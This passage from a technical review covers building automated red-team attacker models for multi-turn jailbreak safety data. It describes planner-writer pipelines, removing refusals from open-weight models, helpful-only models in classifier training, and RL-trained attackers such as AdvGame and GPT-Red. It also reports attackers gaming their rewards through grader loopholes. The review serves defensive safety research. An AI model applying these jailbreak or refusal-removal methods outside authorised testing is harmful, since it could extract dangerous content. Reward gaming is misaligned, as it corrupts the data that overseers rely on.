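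Most of the benefit is lower cost. The dialogues in XGuard-Train average 5.10 turns, so all 30,695 contain about 157,000 user messages, not counting discarded attempts. Planning takes far fewer requests, perhaps 10,000 if one request covers all the plans for a goal. A developer who runs the writer on its own hardware therefore avoids paying a provider for most of the attacker's output. The saving is smaller than it looks because the judge, a commercial model in this pipeline, also has to read every answer.

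Dividing the work between a planner and a writer helps less with refusals. The planner still sees the undisguised seed goal, so the developer needs a model that will plan the attack, which Llama-3.3-70B usually would not do. A model that will act as the writer may be easier to find, particularly if it sees only one harmless-looking step at a time, but a writer that doesn't know the goal will adapt less well when the target gives an unexpected answer.

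Refusals by the planner also reduce coverage more than refusals by the writer do. Suppose a developer wants three dialogues for each of 10,000 goals (the numbers are invented). If the planner refuses 5% of the goals, the dataset loses all three dialogues for 500 goals, or 1,500 dialogues in total. If the writer instead refuses 5% of dialogues at random, the dataset also loses 1,500 dialogues, but only about one goal should lose all three ($10{,}000 \times 0.05^3 = 1.25$). Real refusals cluster by goal, so the true difference would be smaller.

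Rahman, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of plans, turns and rewrites, but these experiments didn't put GPT-4o in Qwen's place with the plans held fixed, so it is hard to tell how much quality is lost by using the cheaper writer. Rewriting did help a great deal. With ten plans per goal, X-Teaming succeeded on 70.7% of goals without rewriting and 92.7% when Qwen could rewrite a message once, so a modest writer with good feedback can apparently make up for many weak first attempts. Raising the number of plans to 40, without any rewriting, had a similar effect, with success on 97.6% of goals. These percentages fit a set of only 41 goals, so the gap between 92.7% and 97.6% is two goals.

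Some variety may be lost between the plan and the messages. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the plans for a goal differed by turning each text into a vector and comparing the vectors. Higher scores mean more variety. The plans scored 0.702 and the messages 0.466. For ActorBreaker, in which the same model plans and writes, the scores were 0.278 and 0.288. Qwen may have written similar messages for quite different characters, but some of the drop would probably occur with any writer, because a plan names its character and setting explicitly and a message need not.

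Dividing the role between a planner and a writer also makes failures harder to diagnose. When a dialogue fails, the plan may have been poor, or the writer may have followed a good plan badly. X-Teaming calls the planner again if the plan runs out before the attack succeeds, and a refusal at that point can also end the dialogue. By then, the transcript the planner reads may already contain borderline material.

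GPT-4o was both one of the targets for XGuard-Train and the judge in the standard set-up. If it fails to detect some kind of harm in the answers it writes, it may well miss the same harm when it judges them. The harmful answers would then stay in the data as examples for the student to copy. A judge from a different model family would reduce this risk.

### Depending on a provider

An attacker that starts refusing partway through a conversation wastes the turns already generated. *ADVERSA* limits the waste by ending a conversation once its attacker has refused twice in a row.

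A provider may also filter requests and answers outside the model, as Weidener and colleagues suspected Anthropic's service did. In an attacker pipeline, the planning request is probably the most likely to be blocked, because it describes the harm explicitly. Filters can also block the target's answers. If the pipeline saves the resulting error notice as a refusal, the target looks safer than it is and the student trains on the notice. Pipelines should therefore log the service's status codes separately from the text of the answers.

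Account suspension is a risk even when the attacker is an open-weight model, because the target may be commercial. Qwen wrote the messages for XGuard-Train, but they went to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. If the messages were split equally, each model received about 52,000, many of them steps in an attempted jailbreak. A provider could easily mistake that traffic for a persistent, real attacker. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues thank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for credits that paid for part of their experiments, but free credits don't necessarily exempt an account from automatic enforcement.

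Little public evidence shows how often this kind of work leads to filtering or suspension. *TRACE* lists the cost of commercial services among its limitations but doesn't mention either problem. In late 2026, a developer would have to check the provider's current rules and do a small pilot run to find out. Using open-weight targets removes these risks for the target model but not for the attacker, and all three targets that *TRACE* used to generate its data were open-weight.

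Results are hard to reproduce when a provider updates a model without announcing it. Ren and colleagues give dated versions for some commercial models, such as the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they give only the service name for deepseek-chat, which supplied the target's answers and the refusals in SafeMTData. A provider can start using a name like that for a newer model, so anyone repeating the work might get different answers to the same messages.

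Later projects can still use the finished dialogues, since those don't change. But the developer can no longer extend the dataset under the same conditions, or tell whether a drop in completion rate comes from a new prompt or a new model. Using a dated version of the model solves this until the provider retires that version. Downloaded parameters last as long as somebody keeps a copy, even for a model like WizardLM-2, which Microsoft withdrew soon after releasing it.

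A developer who has to use a service that changes over time can run the same seed goals before each batch and compare completion rates. With 50 goals and a completion rate near 80%, two runs could differ by about 16 percentage points by chance if the results were independent, so a check of this size would detect only major changes in refusal behaviour.

Approved-access programmes for researchers can help, but what they offer varies. A provider might give free credits, promise not to suspend the account, loosen its filters or supply a version of the model that refuses less. Credits and a promise about the account don't make the model refuse less, because it has no information about the approval unless the developer mentions it in the prompt. Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, a government institute, had access to a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 but found that it refused some safety research. A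 developer applying for access should therefore ask whether approval reduces the model's refusals or only affects the account, and whether it covers using the model as an attacker, a target or both.

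## What is gained and lost with a model that has no safeguards?

A model without safeguards will write dialogues for most of the seed goals that a stricter attacker declines, including severe ones. Removing safeguards also gives the developer more models to choose from. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that earlier studies mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, because better-safeguarded models tend to refuse the role. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them all as attackers, including Llama-3.3-70B, which usually declined the role when Rahman, Rohde and colleagues tried the released version. But a model that accepts the role may still perform it poorly, and removing safeguards after release can damage its other abilities.

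### Helpful-only, base and safety-stripped models

Laboratories keep helpful-only models for internal use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe them as optimised for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. These models have no refusal training to undo, so using one avoids the damage that undoing it can cause.

A base model has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It hasn't been trained to refuse, but it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so a developer using one as an attacker would have to give it the beginning of a transcript and let it continue. It might write more like a real person than a chat model does, because it has learned mostly from text by people, but it would probably also stray from the seed goal. None of the works discussed here tests a base model as an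 attacker, so this is a guess.

A safety-stripped model keeps the original model's training in conversation, so it is much easier to use than a base model. The names for these models aren't always used consistently. Panfilov and colleagues also apply "helpful-only" to the attackers in earlier jailbreak studies, some of which were released models that had little safety training to begin with.

### Why refusal can go while ability stays

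A model gets most of its knowledge and command of language from the first stage of training. Refusal training comes later and is much smaller. It mostly changes how the model responds to requests it already understands, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call safety training "shallow".

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews research on how refusal and safety training work inside a model. Abliteration removes refusal by editing a model's parameters directly. In many chat models, refusal seems to depend largely on one simple internal signal, and suppressing it leaves most other behaviour intact. Researchers disagree about how well this describes newer models. Another study in the review found that a common form of safety training left a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. There is also evidence that models represent the harmfulness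 of a request separately from the decision to refuse. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still recognise a harmful request, which could help it disguise one.

Removal of safeguards is often incomplete. Young put 972 harmful prompts to ten released models, which refused 80.2% of them on average. Young's 42 edited versions refused 31.5%, and eight versions published by others refused 6.4%. Young limited how far each edit could change a model's behaviour, which probably explains much of the gap. The prompts asked directly for harmful content, so the figures don't show how often the same models would refuse to write an attack. A developer who picks a model because its name includes "uncensored" should still measure its completion rate, as with any other attacker model.

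### What removal costs

Panfilov and colleagues scored all 22 models before and after removal. The table shows seven of them, with the score after removal and the change in percentage points.

| Model with refusals removed | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Psychology questions in MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93 (+2) | 67 (0) | 59 (−1) | 77 (−1) |
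| Qwen2.5-72B | 90 (−3) | 57 (−18) | 62 (−1) | 73 (−5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86 (+4) | 54 (−16) | 60 (+4) | 73 (−3) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 87 (−3) | 51 (−15) | 56 (−1) | 71 (−2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 (−5) | 42 (−8) | 40 (−1) | 59 (−1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 67 (−9) | 38 (−11) | 39 (−1) | 58 (−3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 (−5) | 43 (−18) | 46 (+1) | 62 (−4) |

General knowledge hardly changed. None of the 22 models' MMLU-Pro scores moved by more than four points. In school mathematics, 12 models got worse, seven got better and three stayed the same.

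The clearest loss was in following instructions. IFEval tests this with instructions that software can check, such as a word limit or a required format. After their safeguards were removed, 20 of the 22 models did worse on it, and the average loss was about seven points. This matters for an attacker, which has to keep its messages in a fixed format and obey instructions such as not mentioning the goal yet. The larger Qwen2.5 models lost the most. Llama-3.3-70B, which refuses far more often as released, lost nothing, so at least one of the models that most need their refusals removed can apparently follow instructions just as well afterward.

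Psychology scores are also relevant because Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more closely with social-science scores than with science and engineering scores. Psychology scores fell for 18 of the 22 models, with an average drop of 2.5 points across all 22, while scores on the mathematics questions in the same test rose slightly. A drop of this size on a multiple-choice test probably has little effect on a conversation.

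Other comparisons found anything from almost no loss of ability to severe damage. In Young's 2026 tests, the average change over five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. The largest individual losses were in writing code, up to 13.2 points among the main set of models. Young's earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), ran ability tests on only four models and found the most damage in school mathematics, where scores changed by +1.51 to −18.81 points depending on the model and the tool.

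The worst case comes from *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026). A broad edit lowered Phi4-Mini's scores by 22.4 points on a general knowledge test and 28.1 in school mathematics, while a narrower edit kept both scores within two points of the original. The damage therefore depended on the edit as well as the model. By contrast, *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that three code-writing models almost stopped refusing and still produced valid code with the requested structure, though it didn't test whether the code worked.

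Losses in coding or arithmetic matter little for an attacker that only has to hold a conversation. Losses in reasoning could matter more, since the attacker may have to plan several turns ahead and work out why the target became more cautious. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing refusals from four reasoning models lowered their scores on hard reasoning tests in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. A developer who uses one model to plan the attack and another to write the messages therefore has more reason to be careful about removing the planner's safeguards than the writer's.

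Ability tests can also miss changes in how a model writes. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models and their stripped versions to predict whether shares would rise or fall. The stripped models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. When asked to criticise their own decisions, they wrote more and used fewer words of doubt. Confidence rose in one model family and fell in the other. Refusal can't explain these differences, because neither original model refused in 10,800 decisions.

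This is a single-author draft about share prices, and attacker models without safeguards may not show the same tendencies. If they do, their messages could sound overconfident.

### What willingness does not supply

Removing a model's refusals makes it attempt attacks but doesn't make it skilled at them, as Bullwinkel and colleagues showed with Qwen2.5-14B. Young's 2026 review describes a similar result on a security task, where removing refusals raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the model's score only from 0.46 to 0.50.

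An attacker needs some knowledge of how people get around safeguards. A model's training data may cover a few techniques, but these may be outdated or unsuited to the target. Sharma and colleagues put descriptions of known techniques in their helpful-only model's prompt instead of relying on what it had learned in training. A developer can do the same with any attacker, so this gap is fairly easy to fill.

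Persistence is harder to instill with a prompt. The attacker has to keep pursuing its goal through several pleasant, harmless exchanges, and the attacker in *ADVERSA* drifted into thanking its target. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, a helpful-only attacker succeeded more often when it could read each of the target's answers and revise its attack than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

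Removing an attacker model's safeguards may make it more likely to write the harmful content itself. Panfilov and colleagues found that models stripped of their safeguards often answered the harmful request in their instructions instead of trying to get the target to answer it. They corrected this with more training on ordinary instructions, so the models' ability scores reflect that training too. In a data pipeline, an attacker that answers the request would put the harmful text on the user's side of the dialogue. The target might then only summarise or comment on that text, and a lenient judge could count this as a success even though the target had added nothing harmful.

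An attacker that is too blunt has a milder version of the same fault. If the seed goal is the fake bank letter from the earlier example, the attacker asks for the letter in its first message, and the target refuses. The attacker then rephrases the request four times, and the target refuses each time. The dialogue has five turns and counts towards the completion rate, but it teaches the student only to refuse a plain request, which the student probably does already.

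A developer who keeps only successful dialogues will discard this dialogue, wasting the compute used to generate it. At the 10.8% success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' stripped Llama-3.1-8B, a developer would need about nine seed goals for each successful dialogue. Running a safety classifier on first messages would catch many of these blunt messages before the pipeline generates the remaining turns.

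*GPT-Red* says an attacker should be able to produce different kinds of attack, even for the same goal. There is no obvious reason why removing refusals would help with this. If a model without safeguards tends to use one approach, such as claiming to write a novel, it will now use that approach on every seed goal, and the student may learn to be suspicious of anyone who says they are writing a novel. Using different plans, starting characters and attacker models can all help, as with an attacker that has its safeguards.

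### How laboratories use helpful-only models

The fullest public account comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that read users' messages and the model's answers, and stop harmful exchanges. The student here is a filter rather than the chat model, but somebody still has to write a large number of harmful messages to train it.

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A helpful-only model writes queries that cover the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another prompted model filters out accidental refusals, which suggests that even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses. The pipeline then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers generally improved as the researchers added more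 kinds of variation.

A helpful-only model also writes attacks, using the same queries as seed goals. For a multi-turn attack, the model first outlines the stages of the conversation and then writes each stage separately. This ensures long, complex attacks, and it should also help with restraint, because the model decides in advance when the attack will become explicit. The pipeline adds successful attacks to a pool and can use them as examples in later prompts.

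Helpful-only models also judge whether each attack worked, but at first this check was too loose. Many attacks that passed had produced something harmful that didn't answer the original question. Training on these attacks made the classifiers worse at detecting jailbreaks, and training on everything that passed the first check also made them block too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore added another check, in which a helpful-only model answers the original question directly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares that answer with the response the attack obtained. Attacks stay in the data only if the two overlap enough.

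For any developer whose attacker model doesn't refuse, this is useful evidence that additional dialogues can do harm if they miss the goal. The check also requires a model that will answer the seed goal directly. A developer without one would need another reference, such as a written description of what a harmful answer would contain.

In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while increasing refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But when the researchers used the automated attacks in training, those attacks and a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same topics generally made up less than 2% of the samples. The rest of the data probably accounts for most of the improvement, so these results are weak evidence of how good the helpful-only model was as a multi-turn attacker.

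Anthropic kept using the method. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the older design with a newer one that reads questions and answers together. They trained both on synthetic data made in the same way.

OpenAI has also used a helpful-only attacker, in the *GPT-Red* experiment on persistence. The model received no further training and worked only from a prompt. Its task was to make another model break a higher-priority instruction, such as one from the developer, rather than to obtain harmful content. OpenAI used the experiment to test the attacker's tools, but trained a dedicated attacker to produce adversarial data for its own models.

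### What outside developers can get

A laboratory can build a helpful-only version of a recent model and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes, and it knows exactly how it trained that version. None of the outside groups discussed so far reports using a laboratory's helpful-only model as its attacker.

Many models with their safeguards removed are available. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory to run. These counts are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the listings, and some listings may contain the same model. About 41% of all the listings were for models with between three and eight billion parameters. Models of that size are easy to run on a single computer but are often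 weak attackers.

It is much harder to know what one of these models is. Some publishers edit the parameters, some fine-tune the model to comply, and others merge it with a different model, which may add abilities and behaviours that the original lacked. At least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one, so most have little track record to check. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, usually from models whose safeguards someone else had removed, so a developer who downloads a copy may not be getting it from the person who knows how the model was changed. The original model's licence conditions may also still apply.

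Even a careful description isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. When Young repeated ten edits, changing little except the random starting point of the search, the share of harmful prompts the models refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2.

Fafuła found two faults of this kind. One stripped Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, the file that sets how the software formats a conversation for the model. The template garbled the system prompt without producing an error, so Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the correct file. In an attacker pipeline, the system prompt often contains the seed goal and the instructions, so the same fault could make a good attacker look incompetent. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła had compared an original model with a stripped one, each compressed with a different tool, and the main finding disappeared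 once both models ran uncompressed.

Checking for such faults takes some work but no special access. Fafuła compared each stripped model's files with the official release and confirmed that both versions received exactly the same prompt. A developer can also run both versions on the same harmless conversations and look for a drop in quality. Keeping a local copy of any model that passes is also worthwhile, because hosted models can disappear. By the time 10a Labs published its report, the account responsible for 936 of the compressed copies was gone from Hugging Face, along with its models.

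## When is it worth training a model to be the attacker?

Training an attacker makes the most sense when prompted models no longer get harmful answers from the target often enough. Unlike removing a model's refusals, training can improve its skill at attacking, because the developer rewards the attacks that work. But the developer has to pay for the training, the attacker may come to rely on a few tricks, and the trained model would be useful to people who mean harm.

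The idea goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one model wrote test questions for another and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. The researchers also used that feedback to improve the model that wrote the questions. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to several rounds, in which the attacker and the target improved in turn. Such work usually relied on content-safety classifiers to decide which attacks had succeeded. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker trained this way may learn to produce only one kind of harm, such as profanity, even if the classifier can detect many others.

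### Imitation first, then reward

Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example attacks, which teaches it to write attacks instead of refusing and to use the required format. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attacks, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, used both stages to build a multi-turn attacker from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on 397 example conversations that included the attacker's reasoning before each message. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 500 harmful goals against a small target, Llama-3.2-1B, with up to five messages per conversation. The reward was 1 if a safety classifier found a harmful, relevant answer anywhere in the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

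The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same goal. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, each attempt gets a score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that goal. With 32 independent attempts, an attacker that succeeds 1% of the time has just over a one in four chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 97% chance. The attacker therefore needs either some initial skill or an easy target, which is a good reason to fine-tune it first and to practise on a small model.

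Reinforcement learning can also undo the fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' early runs, the share of outputs in the wrong format rose from almost zero to over 70%. Most early attempts failed, and the researchers think training penalised everything in them, including the correct formatting. They fixed this with a form of loss masking that exempts format markers in failed conversations from the penalty.

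The finished attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 targets, with one conversation per goal. The version trained only with fine-tuning did worse against all 12. But the fine-tuning stage may be unnecessary for a model that already accepts the attacker role. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA started reinforcement learning directly from the released Qwen3-8B.

### What should the reward count?

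A simple reward for an attack $q$ is

$$R(q) = V(q)\,\bigl[S(q) + \lambda N(q)\bigr]$$

where $V$ is 1 if the attack is valid and 0 if it breaks the rules, $S$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $N$ measures novelty from 0 to 1. The developer chooses $\lambda$ to set how much novelty is worth.

Without the novelty term, the attacker tends to settle on whichever tactic works best. As an invented example, suppose it starts by using three tactics equally often against a target that doesn't change, and they succeed on 60%, 40% and 20% of attempts. After each round, the developer trains the attacker to imitate its successful attacks, so each tactic's share of the successes becomes its share of attempts in the next round.

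| Rounds of training | Tactic A (60% success) | Tactic B (40%) | Tactic C (20%) | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 51% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.4% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% | 60% |

A student trained on the resulting queries would get almost no examples of any tactic except A. A developer who tracked only the attacker's success rate would think training was going well, because that rate improves every round. But if the student learned to resist tactic A, the attacker would have few others to use.

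Now suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and a tactic's novelty is one minus its current share of the attacks. Training that favours whichever tactic has the highest reward will settle at 53% A, 33% B and 13% C, where all three have the same reward. The success rate is then 48%, which is 12 percentage points lower than with A alone.

Rewarding novelty can also reward failed attacks. In this example, an unused tactic that never works would get a reward of 1, almost as much as the 1.07 for each of the others. The developer could reward novelty only when the attack succeeds, using $V S (1 + \lambda N)$, but that protects weak tactics less. With the same numbers, the resulting mix is 80% A, 20% B and no C.

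Padmakumar and colleagues got mixed results when they added a novelty reward for attacks that differed from a reference set written before training. In one set-up, the reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals but improved both variety and success on unfamiliar ones. When they added it to their best set-up, training collapsed and the attacker became almost useless. They gave novelty and success equal weight and did not have the compute to try other weights.

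Some methods encourage variety without changing the reward. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, discard new prompts whose wording overlaps too much with earlier ones. Guo and colleagues had the attacker try several messages at each turn and follow each one as a separate branch. Going from one message to four reduced the overlap between conversations from 0.554 to 0.160. With eight, overlap rose to 0.269 because many branches were near copies. Both measures compare wording, so neither would catch an attacker that keeps rewording the same tactic.

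OpenAI got more varied attacks by training the attacker against several defenders. In preliminary experiments for *GPT-Red*, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using defenders with different strengths created an incentive to find each one's weakness. After one run with nine defenders, attacks that had worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each.

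The validity term matters because a trained attacker will exploit any gap between the reward and what the developer wants. In an early NVIDIA experiment, the attacker was supposed to be rewarded for eliciting malware, but the detector only checked whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which produced code but not necessarily malware. Attackers in OpenAI's experiments found similar loopholes. In one case, the target was told never to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation.

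In safety data, such false successes would teach the student to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's checks for jailbreaks also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. That would catch some safety-stripped attackers, which wrote the harmful content themselves. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) instead checks that an attack keeps the meaning of its seed goal. Without that check, the attacker could replace a severe goal with a mild one and still earn the reward.

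### Does the starting model need its refusals removed?

The NVIDIA study is useful here because its starting model, Qwen3-8B, still had its safety training. Padmakumar and colleagues took 15 adversarial goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, and kept six others out of training. They used a much larger Qwen3 model to generate specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise them, then combined these into 36,220 training prompts, each an instruction for Qwen3-8B to write one attack.

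The same large model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each training goal, and a judge used them to decide whether the target's answer met the goal. The reward scheme that worked best gave −0.2 for an output with no readable attack, 0 for a readable attack that failed and 1 for a success. The penalty trains the attacker to keep the format even when none of its attacks work.

Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals it was trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on the six new goals. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals but was passed over because it scored lower on the validation set, which contained only training goals. Three passes through the data gave the best results on training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

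The gap between familiar and new goals probably overstates how badly the skill generalises. Most of the training goals concerned offensive text, such as insults, threats and sexual content, while all the new ones concerned code or control characters. A model scored the familiar goals using the same kind of questions that had supplied the reward, while pattern-matching software scored the new ones. That software missed some successful attacks, and it recorded no successes on a few goals because the prompts had drifted away from what it could detect. Each result also comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the differences between versions.

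Even so, the study shows that a developer doesn't always have to remove a model's refusals before training it to attack. It doesn't show whether removing them would have helped, because it didn't test a Qwen3-8B with its refusals removed. Other models may need this step first. Paulus and colleagues used the released Qwen2.5-7B as one attacker, but for another they needed a Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, because the released version refused to write attacks.

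NVIDIA's attacker also writes only single messages, which is a limitation for multi-turn safety data. The researchers left the question of whether its attacks make good training data to future work.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

A student that trains on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those. AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues, trains the attacker and the defender at the same time so that each has to adapt to the other. The defender is the model the developer wants to make safer, so it is both the target and the student.

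The attacker and defender are separate models, unlike in the earlier self-play experiments, where one model played both roles and also refused when it was the attacker. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewords it. It succeeds if the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The defender has the opposite aims, so it can't win by refusing everything.

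In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. Rewarding the attacker whenever the defender does badly sounds simpler, but the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

Paulus and colleagues also tested the effect of changing one part of the method at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that still drew a harmful answer.

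| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Newest models write the training examples | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker halved harmful answers on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Two other choices mattered more. In the full method, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, and the training examples come from a running average of recent versions of each model, which makes training more stable. A developer with a limited budget might therefore improve the judge before training the attacker.

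The gains held up against attacks that adapt to the defender. The success rate of PAIR, a method in which a model repeatedly refines its prompt, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. But the Llama defender's compliance with harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues call the loss slight, which fits the Qwen result (100% to 94.4%) better than this one. On another set of safe requests, the Llama defender's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

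OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the same idea on a far larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5, and its main task was prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. An attacker might hide such instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while doing something else. *GPT-Red* describes a training loop that works roughly as follows:

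1. The system picks an ordinary task, a defender, a harmful goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack.
3. Software and model-based checks reject attacks that break the rules, such as editing something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
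5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack meets its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both models then learn from the result.

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. One worked only from a prompt, another could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third was trained alongside the defender. The trained attacker produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest. This is the best evidence here that training the attacker improves the defender, though the experiment covered prompt injection in the chat itself.

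GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than people did. OpenAI took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human participants' attacks, and had its models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks and better when it could, and GPT-Red did best. GPT-Red hadn't seen the scenarios before, but it may have trained against GPT-5.1, since its training used a range of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

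OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in an internal copy of the competition, it succeeded in under 4% of attempts. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one difficult class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to training on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, which is a more independent test, although people wrote those attacks for older models.

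These results provide little evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks. GPT-Red did practise some by steering an ordinary conversation towards a forbidden request, and a rubric measured how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. But OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The robustness results for GPT-5.6 all cover prompt injection, so a developer can use the training method but shouldn't assume the same gains against jailbreaks.

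### What does a trained attacker cost?

NVIDIA's runs used 16 H100 GPUs for about 15 hours per pass through the data, or about 720 GPU-hours for three passes. AdvGame used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 GPU-hours, which included training the defender. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, either run would cost a little over $2,000. The full cost would be higher, because a developer also has to pay for failed runs and the search for good settings, and needs someone who can fix unstable training. GPT-Red used far more compute, about as much as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model.

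Training an attacker can also require far fewer resources. Saha and colleagues used models of one to two billion parameters and compressed them to save memory. One model expanded harmful prompts and another disguised their purpose. The researchers retrained both once the pipeline had collected about 1,000 successful examples. On several sets of harmful prompts, student models trained on the resulting data were 17.1% safer by an automated score than students trained on a human-labelled dataset 6 to 11 times larger. But the researchers had first removed the students' existing safety training, and they warn results may differ for models that keep it.

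It is harder to say how long a trained attacker remains useful. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against only one weak target, a one-billion-parameter model, yet it succeeded on 86% of goals against GPT-4o and 71% against Claude Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's experiments, however, attackers trained against an unchanging defender did worse against others. Part of the explanation may be that a multi-turn attacker can read each answer and adjust, so it learns a general way of responding as well as particular attacks.

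Newer targets are still likely to be harder. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The targets in Guo and colleagues' tests date from 2025 or earlier, so an attacker trained the same way might do much worse against a frontier model from late 2026. A developer should plan to retrain the attacker, or at least test it again, whenever the target changes.

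An attacker that works on many models is also more dangerous if it leaks. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping trained attackers, their prompts and their training records in controlled settings for authorised testing. Guo and colleagues plan to share their attacker only with verified researchers who agree to use it for defence and not pass it on, although they promise to release their training code. A small team without secure storage and access controls might reasonably decide not to train an attacker for this reason alone.

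### When does a small team gain more from prompting?

Prompting is usually better for a modest dataset, because a developer can discard failed attempts and try again. X-Teaming, which relies on prompted models, succeeded on 48% of goals against GPT-4o when Guo and colleagues allowed one attempt per goal. Its developers had reported 94.3% with up to ten plans per goal. The trained attacker reached 86% with a single attempt, so its advantage is largely that it needs fewer attempts.

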